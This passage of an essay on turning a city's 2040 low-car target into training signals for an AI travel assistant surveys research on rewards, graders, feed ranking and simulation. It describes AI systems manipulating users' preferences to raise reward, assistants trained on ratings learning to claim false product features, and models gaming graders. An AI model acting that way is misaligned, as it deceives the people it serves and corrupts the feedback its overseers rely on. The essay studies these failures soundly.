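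In both projects, people chose rules of conduct for a chatbot rather than a future. Huang and colleagues told participants that the result would be rules for training one, and their moderators removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. They would probably also have removed a statement that cities should have fewer cars. Neither project asked participants to decide what to give up for a target, which is the hardest part of choosing one. Residents who support fewer cars in general, for example, may oppose a parking charge on their own street. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and OpenAI's participants judged each answer in isolation.

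A city could adapt the voting method by asking residents to compare complete descriptions of 2040, including costs, and then giving the council the results. No published project seems to have tried this.

### Speaking for people who are not there yet

None of these processes includes the residents of 2040. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed a partial remedy called Future Design, in which some participants negotiate as an "imaginary future generation". *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence to a game that Kamijo, Saijo and others ran with Japanese students.

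The students played in successive groups of three, each standing for a generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and divide the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which lowered both options for the next group by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group's options unchanged. Later groups faced the same dilemma with whatever remained. In some groups, one student had instructions to speak for later groups but was still paid from their own group's share.

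Of the groups with such a spokesperson, 60% (21 of 35) chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% (7 of 25) of those without one. The spokespeople also influenced the other members of their groups, 54% of whom ended up favoring the sustainable option, compared with 28% of students in groups without a spokesperson. These 60 decisions are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and there were only 12 chains.

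Later studies mostly found effects in the same direction. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) tested a one-player version. Participants first imagined themselves in the next generation and wrote down what they would ask of the present one, then returned to the present and decided. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option. Kuo and colleagues ran their own online survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses. Half the respondents answered open questions that led them to imagine the lives of future generations, and this raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing policy by 11%, though the choice was hypothetical.

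The method does not work everywhere. Kuo and colleagues report that in Bangladesh it had a significant effect on rural residents but little on urban ones, and that another study found no increase in people's willingness to donate to environmental organizations. People's concern for the future may also depend on who they think will come after them. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes experiments that grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players were more likely to choose the sustainable option if the money would go to future members of their own group, and grouping by Japanese or Chinese nationality gave a similar result. Residents who expect newcomers to make up much of the city in 2040 may therefore care less about its future.

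The game also makes the spokesperson's job unrealistically easy. Later players want more money, but nobody knows what the residents of 2040 will want. Some may be grateful for quiet streets, while others may own clean, silent cars and resent the missing roads. The spokesperson is a present-day resident who has to guess, and no future resident can correct that guess or vote the spokesperson out. Future Design can make a council consider people it would otherwise forget, but it can't obtain their consent, so it justifies decisions that keep options open better than it justifies any exact number.

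### Approval from judges that the system has changed

Future Design deliberately changes how people judge a plan, but its participants know they are playing a role. An assistant that talks to residents every day could change their judgment without anyone noticing. In the experiments described earlier, chatbots shifted people's moral views for at least two weeks. This is a problem for any system whose developers measure success by approval. Suppose that better bus connections would raise support for the plan by 1 percentage point, and a stream of one-sided stories about traffic deaths would raise it by 5. A system rewarded for support would learn to tell the stories, and the approval would then be evidence of the system's influence rather than the plan's merit.

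*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function, but in this paper the function depends on θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.

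In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. Over H recommendations the total is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

If leaving Bob alone scores zero, converting him scores higher when there are three or more recommendations. Maximizing his satisfaction as he experiences it is then enough to make the system manipulate him, even if no one instructs it to.

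However, the same numbers could fit a resident who hates her first bike ride to work and enjoys every later one. Most people would find that change harmless or even good. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that the mathematical structure of a situation may not be enough to tell whether an influence is legitimate. Legitimacy depends on how the change happened, for example whether the resident learned something from riding or an assistant frightened her away from driving.

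They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgment counts, and find all of them wanting.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into more easily satisfied judges |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections, so a single conversion can justify everything |
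| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old views, and can still change people for the worse |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the natural course of their views unchanged | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
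| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can turn people against it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to optimizing real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training on human preferences to optimizing final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

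The last notion in the table is the most cautious. It requires that, for every state of mind θ,

EU_θ(system) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total score as a person in that state would judge it. Among the policies that pass, the system must use one that no other passing policy improves on for some states without making it worse for others. A plan that breaks with habit will rarely pass. If a resident could ever be in a frame of mind in which she valued driving above everything else, that would be enough to block a policy that discouraged it. The test might still permit a narrower service, such as live bus times, that even committed drivers would not mind.

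A target state is closest to privileged reward, because the system judges every step by one chosen standard. Carroll and colleagues object that somebody has to choose that standard, an objection that is somewhat weaker if an elected council does so in public. The council's choice doesn't answer their other objection, that the system may keep serving an original preference after people come to dislike the result. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, residents could vote for fewer cars, get them and dislike the result, while an assistant that still judged everything by the 2026 vote kept working toward the 30% target.

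Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either build systems so cautious that they do little or judge which influences are acceptable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that this judgment is necessary and make it central to alignment. They would regulate how AI systems shape preferences, so that people's values develop from good information, without manipulation, and in ways they endorse on reflection. They point out that avoiding all influence is impossible. Schools and health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and even the wording of a survey question can change the answer. People favor a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Support might also differ between "only 30% of trips by car" and "70% of trips without one."

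The city can at least keep the assistant from influencing its own evaluation. The council is accountable for the plan, so it should argue for it in public, while the assistant sticks to travel advice and gives its reasons when asked. Developers should not use support for the plan as a training reward. The council could also give the assistant to a random selection of residents at first and survey everyone with questions fixed in advance. Answers from residents without it would show roughly how opinion was changing on its own, although they would also hear from neighbors who used it. If support rose faster among users, the council would need to find out whether their journeys had improved or the assistant had merely persuaded them.

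## How could a target state become a training signal?

Once the council has adopted the 30% target and decided what the travel assistant may do, the developers still need a way to make some answers more likely than others. They could reward the assistant when the city moves closer to the target, or have another model grade its answers against the milestones of a backcast. They could train it on documents about life in 2040, or collect feedback from people who have seen the probable consequences of its advice. They could also leave the model unchanged and supply the target each time it answers. Researchers have tried something like each of these methods, but not to reach a future that a public had chosen.

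### Backcasting with probabilities

To reward progress before 2040, the developers need a way to value the city's condition in the years until then. Backward induction, a formal method related to backcasting, does this. According to MathWorld's *Backward Induction*, the method solves the last stage of a decision problem first, uses the result to find the best choice at the stage before, and continues back to the start.

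For the city, the last stage is 2040. Let V_2040(s) be 1 if condition s of the city satisfies the end state and 0 if it does not. For every earlier year t,

V_t(s) = the highest average of V_(t+1)(s′) that any affordable measure can achieve,

where s′ is the city's condition a year later. V_t(s) is then the best available chance of reaching the target from s. If every measure had a certain result, V would always be 0 or 1, and the conditions with a value of 1 would form the sets G(t) of the earlier backcast.

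Suppose, using invented figures, that the city has a 70% chance of reaching its target if the new services are running by 2032, and a 10% chance if they are not. The services have a 90% chance of being ready in time if the council commits the money in 2028, and a 30% chance if it postpones the vote. Committing therefore gives the city a 64% chance of reaching its target (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64), and postponing gives it a 28% chance (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28). The car share in 2028 is the same either way.

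Backward induction needs much more information than a workshop can provide. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes it as continuing until the best action is known for every possible situation at every point in time. Nobody can list every possible condition of a city, let alone the probability of moving from one to another. People in a workshop can also change the target if the steps toward it look unacceptable, whereas backward induction takes the goal as given.

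### Rewarding each step toward 30%

A reward that arrives only in 2040 is no use for training an assistant now. Developers of reinforcement learning systems often add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a technique called shaping. This can go wrong if, for example, the assistant earns a point for every percentage point by which the car share falls and loses nothing when it rises. The assistant would then keep earning points if a city's car share swung between 60% and 58% forever, even though the city never got any closer to 30%.

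Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, traced well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape. A learner that goes around in a circle comes back to the same height, so it gains nothing.

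For the city, the potential could be minus the distance from the target in percentage points, so that Φ = −|car share − 30|. With γ = 1, a fall from 60% to 58% raises the potential from −30 to −28 and earns 2, and a return to 60% loses 2. The full fall from 60% to 30% earns 30, whether the car share falls steadily or hardly moves until 2032. A further fall from 30% to 28% loses 2, so the reward gives no incentive to cut car use below the target.

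Individual rewards make less sense when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a city that stays at 60% receives 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3 every year, while one that stays at 30% receives nothing. Over an endless future with the same discount, staying at 60% has no advantage over other courses that start there, because they all receive 30 in total. But developers of language models usually score each answer separately, so they would do better to keep γ at 1.

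Under standard conditions, shaping of this form does not change which policy is best. Wiewiora shows that in Q-learning, a common method in which the learner estimates the long-run value of each action, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by the potential. Shaping can therefore give the learner a head start, while the original reward still defines success. The conditions fail if the city stops counting rewards in 2040. The intermediate potentials then cancel, leaving Φ(2040) − Φ(2026), which rewards ending near 30%. The city wants that, but it would also need to build its other requirement, that no income group makes fewer trips than in 2026, into the potential.

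Distance from 30% is also a poor measure of progress in the early years, because the 2028 vote does not change the car share and so gets no reward. If the potential were the chance of success from the backward calculation, postponing the vote would bring a penalty of 0.64 − 0.28 = 0.36. Ng, Harada and Russell show how to build potentials from subgoals as well as distances, and the dated conditions of a backcast would be natural subgoals. Nobody seems to have tried this with a social target.

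### One answer among a million trips

The larger difficulty is that the formula rewards the city's progress, while the developers have to reward the assistant's individual answers. Suppose an answer persuades one resident to take the bus instead of driving. In a city with a million trips a day, this lowers that day's car share by 0.0001 percentage points. Weather, holidays and roadworks might easily move it by a full point. If that variation is random, the developers would have to average 100 million days, or about 270,000 years, to bring the random error down to the size of the effect.

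Rewarding every answer according to the city's result for the month would not teach the model which answers to repeat, because a useful bus suggestion and a careless car suggestion from the same month would earn the same reward.

The developers could instead reward the assistant each time a resident follows its advice and takes a bus. But the trip records do not show who would have taken the bus anyway, so the assistant could receive large rewards for recommending buses to people who already use them. The right reward is the difference between what happened and what would have happened after another answer, but nobody can observe that other outcome.

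Random assignment solves this problem for whole versions of the assistant. Suppose 10,000 residents use version A for a month and another 10,000 use version B. If personal car shares vary between residents with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.42 points. A true difference of 1 point would be statistically significant about two times in three. This is useful for choosing between two versions, but the experiment produces only one comparison a month, and reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of scored answers. The city's car share is therefore better suited to checking a trained assistant than to training one.

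### Grading answers against dated milestones

A grader can score an answer in seconds because it looks only at the answer and at what the assistant knew. It would be a language model with a written list of criteria taken from the backcast. For a trip in 2029, before the night buses start, the list might include these:

- Every service in the answer runs on the day of the trip.
- All travel times are accurate, including the time by car.
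- The answer puts the car first only if the best alternative takes more than a set number of minutes longer.
- If there is no acceptable alternative, the assistant reports the gap to the city.

Someone has to work out these criteria because most milestones describe the city rather than the assistant's answers. For example, the backcast caps the car share at 54% in 2032. Under the invented response rule used earlier, this corresponds to an assistant that suggests a car for 30% of trips. A grader that sees one answer at a time cannot check that percentage, but it can apply a time limit, and the developers can adjust the limit until the percentage is right.

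Suppose that for ten typical requests the best alternative takes 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 25, 40 and 70 minutes longer than driving. With a limit of 20 minutes, the assistant suggests a car for the last three, where going without one would add the most time. With a uniform reward against cars under the penalized formula described earlier, habit would determine which trips change first. The limit also puts a value on residents' time that the council could debate in public, and the council could set a lower limit for people who have trouble walking.

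This grader is hypothetical, but some of its parts exist. OpenAI's experiment with fifteen beneficial traits based its reward on criteria written for each conversation. *Positive Alignment* describes projects in which members of the public write the criteria for a particular prompt, recording which response they prefer and why. Other people can then inspect and dispute a single criterion. A resident who thought 20 minutes was too long could object to that number without rejecting the whole grader.

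*Positive Alignment* also warns that a model used as a judge becomes a "black-box moral arbiter" when its principles conflict. If one criterion favors the bus and another favors the safety of a woman traveling alone at night, the grader's choice between them will shape thousands of later answers. The city could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how to resolve common conflicts and having people review the others.

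Graders typically fail when the model learns to satisfy the criteria without serving their purpose. If the list rewards mentioning an alternative to the car, the assistant can add a sentence about buses that nobody will read. The same happens if the list includes a measure, such as the tram, instead of a condition. Because a grader judges only text, it can also give full marks to advice that every resident ignores.

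### Stories by the people who will live there

Training on documents requires no scores. During midtraining, developers add texts in which the target state has been achieved. In the experiments described earlier, training on documents about well-behaved AI could change which options a model chose, but it less reliably changed what the model did when it had a task to finish.

A 2026 proposal would have members of the public write such documents, to address problems in two fields. Researchers who study public participation in AI collect rich accounts of what people value, then reduce them to rankings or short rules because most training methods can't use anything longer. Midtraining can use whole stories, but developers have mostly relied on synthetic ones, which may lack variety, and a capable model might recognize them as made up and discount them. Stories written by communities could help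 with both problems. They could also give people some influence over open models, which few people can shape even though anyone can download them.

The proposal is an untested outline. It concerns stories about how an AI assistant should behave, so using it for a city would extend it. The future workshops described earlier already produce suitable material, such as the nurse's journey home in 2040.

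Collecting enough text could be difficult. If each resident's story is about 1,000 tokens, or 750 words, a city would need 340,000 stories to match the 340 million tokens in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, and even that may have been too few. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used only about 5 million tokens, equivalent to 5,000 stories, but the effect shrank with further training. A city would probably have to ask a language model to write many variations on each story, which would bring back some of the synthetic text that the proposal is meant to avoid. Developers could also repeat suitable existing documents in the training data, such as accounts by families who have given up their cars. *Positive Alignment* recommends this kind of selection so that the training data reflect aspirations more than the average of the web.

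The stories would also come mostly from residents with free time and confidence in their writing, and a parent working two jobs might contribute nothing. Moderators would have to decide whether to include a story about a man who loses his job because he can no longer drive to it. Leaving it out would make the collection more cheerful, but the assistant would be less prepared to help someone in his position.

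Unlike rewards, documents can also lead a model to mistake a description of the future for a description of the present. After training on thousands of stories about the night bus, the assistant might tell someone in 2029 to wait for it, even though the service hasn't started. Clear dates would help, as would stories about how the assistant acts before the target is reached, such as the stopgap advice it gives until the bus starts. Even then, the shipping-clerk experiment suggests that the trip logs could easily outweigh the stories.

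### Feedback after the consequences

People usually rate an answer as soon as they have read it. A resident who reads "the express bus takes 15 minutes" may rate it highly, then change her mind at the bus stop. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which collects the rating after simulating what happens next.

Their argument compares two estimates of how useful a conversation will be. Let U(s) be what the person eventually gains if the true state of the world is s. When she gives an immediate rating, she estimates

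the average of U(s) over the states she believes possible after the conversation.

The assistant can raise this number by changing her beliefs, even if nothing else improves. With hindsight, the rating instead reflects

the average of U(s) over the states that a simulator produces.

The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by describing things too favorably. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, because its errors do not depend on what the assistant said.

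The researchers tested the idea mainly with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which of three products has it. A larger language model played the customer, talking to the assistant and deciding whether to buy. In one condition the customer rated the assistant immediately, and in the other only after learning how the purchase had turned out. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

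When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the real value of the purchases fell, and the assistant learned to claim features the products did not have. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together, and it admitted when no product met the need. Restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses gave similar results.

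Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of trained assistant with 200 people, who rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers scored a purchase at −1 if it lacked the required feature. If it had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the person paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
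|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why ordinary ratings are a weak signal. People could not tell the two assistants apart until they saw what they had bought. But the study was narrow. It used ten scenarios with prepared answers, the researchers gave participants their requirements, and a single fact decided whether a purchase was good. A language model produced the training ratings, so the results do not show what the assistant would have learned from people's own hindsight ratings.

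A travel assistant could use the method as it stands to avoid promising a 15-minute journey that takes 40. The 30% target is harder, because much of the harm from a car trip falls on other people. As an invented example, suppose driving saves a resident 10 minutes, but her car delays each of the day's 600,000 car trips by 0.003 seconds. The delays add up to 30 minutes, three times what she saves. But if an evaluator shows her only her own day, she has no reason to regret driving.

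Evaluators would therefore have to see the effects of the assistant giving everyone the same kind of advice. Developers could simulate two versions of the city, one for each way of answering, and ask residents which they would rather live in. Their preference would count for all the answers given in the version they chose and against all the answers given in the other. Simulation would also make it easier to tell which answers caused an outcome, because developers could repeat the same day with different answers. Liang and colleagues did not try anything on this scale, and they expect processes with many stages to need more adaptive simulations.

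The typical failure here is a simulation that is convincing but wrong. An assistant cannot directly change a separate simulator's predictions, but over many rounds of training it can learn which recommendations lead to overly favorable ones. Training on real consequences would avoid this problem. *Positive Alignment* calls for training data from interactions over very long periods, so that models learn to resist a momentary wish that conflicts with a person's stated goals. But such data would take years to collect, and residents would have to let the city track their journeys for that long.

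### Supplying the target when the model runs

Developers can give the assistant the date, the city's present car share, the milestones and the 20-minute limit with each request, and tell it how to use them, instead of putting the target into the model's parameters. This is not strictly a training signal, but it may be enough for much of what the city wants. If the council changes the limit on Monday, the assistant can apply the new one on Tuesday. Residents can read the instructions, and further training on trip logs cannot erase them, although it may make the model worse at following them.

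The closest working example is a planning tool from ClimateView, a Swedish company that sells climate software to cities. In the company's white paper, *AI and Sustainability*, Shalit, Dixon and colleagues (2026) criticize most AI tools for climate policy as retrospective. These tools extract and sort measures from existing plans, so they can show a city what others have tried but not what it should try next. Shalit and colleagues think that relying on such tools alone could entrench outdated solutions.

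ClimateView's prototype, the AI Intervention Library, reasons along a causal chain that the company calls Outcome Logic:

intervention → enabling conditions → behavior → shift in activity → outcome.

A planner first chooses a shift in activity, such as a larger share of trips on foot or by bicycle. The system works backward to the conditions that would have to change, such as whether people find cycling safe, comfortable and affordable. It then suggests measures that could bring about each condition, from familiar ones like bike lanes or free public transport at weekends to less obvious ones like higher parking prices or a campaign to change the status of cycling. The system links its suggestions to real examples where it has them, but it can also propose measures without a precedent.

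This is close to the third step of a participatory backcast, the one planners have developed least. The tool needs every link in its causal chain to be correct, but it does not need a record of a city that has already reached the goal. If fear of traffic is not what keeps residents off their bicycles, even a well-reasoned plan for safer streets will not get them cycling.

The evidence so far is feedback from potential users. City officials, researchers, companies and civil society groups tried the prototype in Dortmund in March 2026, and representatives of ten cities tried it in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, in May. According to Shalit and colleagues, participants found it a good source of ideas. In Dortmund they asked for estimates of cost, emissions and harm to particular groups, and some indication of whether a measure would suit their city. In Kaohsiung they noted that many examples seemed to come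 from Europe and North America, so the past record still shapes what the tool offers. All of its content was in English.

The white paper concludes that the prototype proves the approach technically feasible. The prototype does show that a system can generate suggestions this way, but Shalit and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary chatbot or with planners working alone, and no measurements of what any city did afterward. A company also has an interest in presenting its product well. Unlike the travel assistant, the prototype advises planners rather than residents and starts from a direction of change rather than a numerical target with a date.

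A target set in run-time instructions affects only the assistants that receive them, and residents can switch to one whose instructions don't include the 30% target. Even an assistant that has the target may follow a user's impatient request over a paragraph of city policy. An improper change to the target is also as easy to make as a proper one. An official could raise the limit from 20 minutes to 60 without a vote, and residents would notice only that the advice had become worse. The city would therefore need to publish every version of the instructions.

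### Feeds ranked for something other than clicks

The best evidence from everyday use comes from social media, where several experiments replaced the usual ranking of posts with one that served a social aim. Platforms normally use past behavior to predict how likely a user is to click, like, share or reply to each post, and rank posts accordingly. This resembles a travel assistant trained on trip logs, and the resulting rankings don't match what people say they value.

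*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. This was less true of replies, perhaps because people reply to things that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which may explain the mismatch. This explanation is still tentative, since the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and a replication found a slight positive match for Republicans.

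Ranking by engagement also changes the tone of a feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with chronological order. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward political opponents and made readers feel worse about those opponents.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effects of changing how posts are ranked. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds without X's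 help. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that had at least four.

After three days with an unchanged feed, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feed stayed the same. A week later, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their controls, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with roughly three years of change in American polarization. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79. Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also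 reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterward. The changes had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much longer test, found a similar effect. It followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the same election and compared the ordinary feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives, three of which had won a competition among researchers. One favored posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources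 with a range of political views.

Together, the alternatives reduced the main measure of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in people's warmth toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy with the other side, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the project, acknowledges that the reduction in polarization was small. It was statistically significant, but it was one of ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

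These experiments are better evidence for graders and run-time targets than for training, because the platforms' own ranking models did not change. A language model applied a written social criterion to millions of posts, and people's attitudes moved in the intended direction. Researchers chose the aim, "less hostility", which gives a direction but no end point. The experiments also show that a feed alone may be able to do little. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the flagged posts that people would have seen, which moved feelings by 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

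Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because writers would start to produce posts that it favors. They could not test this because each volunteer saw a private version of the feed. In the city, wide adoption might instead weaken the effect. If the assistant persuaded enough people to take the bus, emptier roads would make driving faster, and some residents would go back to their cars.

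## Can progress be tested before the future arrives?

The feed experiments produced results within months, but the city won't have its result until 2040. Until then, developers have to train and judge the assistant with substitutes, such as a traffic simulator or this year's car share. Both rely on past behavior, which the city is trying to change, so they could fail.

### The Lucas critique

A model can forecast well and still mislead a government that uses it to choose a policy. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why in 1976. The large economic models of the time had the form

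y_(t+1) = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x contains outside influences such as taxes, ε is random, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ reflects how people make decisions, which depends on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore θ.

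Household spending was one of Lucas's examples. People base their spending on the income they expect to have in the long run, so they spend more of a lasting raise than of a one-time bonus. If most past changes in income were temporary, an economist who studies them will find that people spend little of their extra income, and will underestimate how much a permanent tax cut would raise spending.

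A travel model that planners fitted while driving was cheap could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a lasting price rise of $1 per car trip lowers the car share by 3 percentage points, because some households sell a car or choose a job near a bus line. A temporary rise lowers it by only half a point. (These numbers are invented.) If 20% of the past variation in price was lasting, the model will find an effect of

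0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 point per dollar.

The model predicts that a permanent $5 charge will reduce the car share from 60% to 55%, but the share would actually fall to 45%. If residents expected the next council to abolish the charge, the share would fall only to 57.5%, so no single estimate of the charge's effect per dollar could be right in both cases.

The model might still forecast next month's traffic well. Lucas noted that economic forecasters kept adjusting their models to recent errors, which improved short-term forecasts but gave no evidence about the effects of a changed policy. Retraining the assistant on every new batch of trip logs has the same limitation.

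In *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy*, Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) criticize climate policy models that represent everyone as one rational average person. Such models leave out people's influence on one another, and that influence can make two very different futures possible from the same starting point. For instance, early investment in solar power lowers its price and attracts more investment. Without that early investment, solar power might remain little used. Cycling could spread in a similar way if each new cyclist made the streets feel safer for the next. Mercure and colleagues recommend simulating many different people who affect each other, but someone then has to write rules for how each simulated person decides.

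### Language models as simulated people

Language models could replace those handwritten rules. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes this for questions such as whether a carbon tax would reduce driving or people would just absorb the cost. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) points out that researchers can place simulated people in futures that no historical data cover. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated taxpayers change how strongly they respond to taxes when the rates change, the kind of adjustment Lucas found missing. But simulated people's reactions come from a model that learned from past text, so researchers still have to check them against those of real people.

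The most thorough check on survey answers is recent. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked sixteen language models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer. They count a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G,

where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the model's mean squared error. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, they were worth 7 to 49. If the true answer is a 60–40 split, a sample of 49 people is typically off by 7 percentage points.

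The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. In surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover populations less represented online, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents.

Asking more models hardly helped, because they made similar mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

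Real answers helped much more. On a set of weekly American polls, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents on its own, and about 50 when its prompt included real results for half of the survey's questions. When pollsters had asked the same question a few weeks earlier, the old result was as accurate as a sample of 286. A recent poll is a far better guide than a simulation as long as little changes, but there is no way yet to poll the residents of 2040.

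Planners also need to know how people will respond to a change. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models economists' preregistered study plans, nearly all for randomized trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The results became public only after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that used the average effect in the other papers. For five of the six models, the stated uncertainty was also about right, with between 75% and 83% of the results falling within the 80% intervals.

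These forecasts are impressive, but studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict. The trials also took place in existing societies, so a good forecast of how a subsidy affects school attendance is weak evidence that forecasts would be as good for a city that rebuilds its transport system.

Forecasts of behavior can be much worse than forecasts of opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small, older models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from ordinary regression. But the estimated effects of the interventions were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of regression, and the largest errors concerned what people did. The correlation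 between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real participants, compared with 0.39 in the simulation with GPT-4o-mini. A simulation of a city might therefore overestimate how many residents who support fewer cars would take the bus instead of driving.

### When the situation is new

Researchers have seldom tested simulated people on unfamiliar situations. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) notes that earlier studies often used famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which reveal less about behavior when rules or incentives change. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions for the same data.

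Available results suggest that accuracy falls with distance from the training data. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On entirely new studies, its predictions matched people's responses 26% better than before the training. When it had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others, the improvement was 71%. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that some predictors built on language models failed badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, and that standard validation did not detect the problem.

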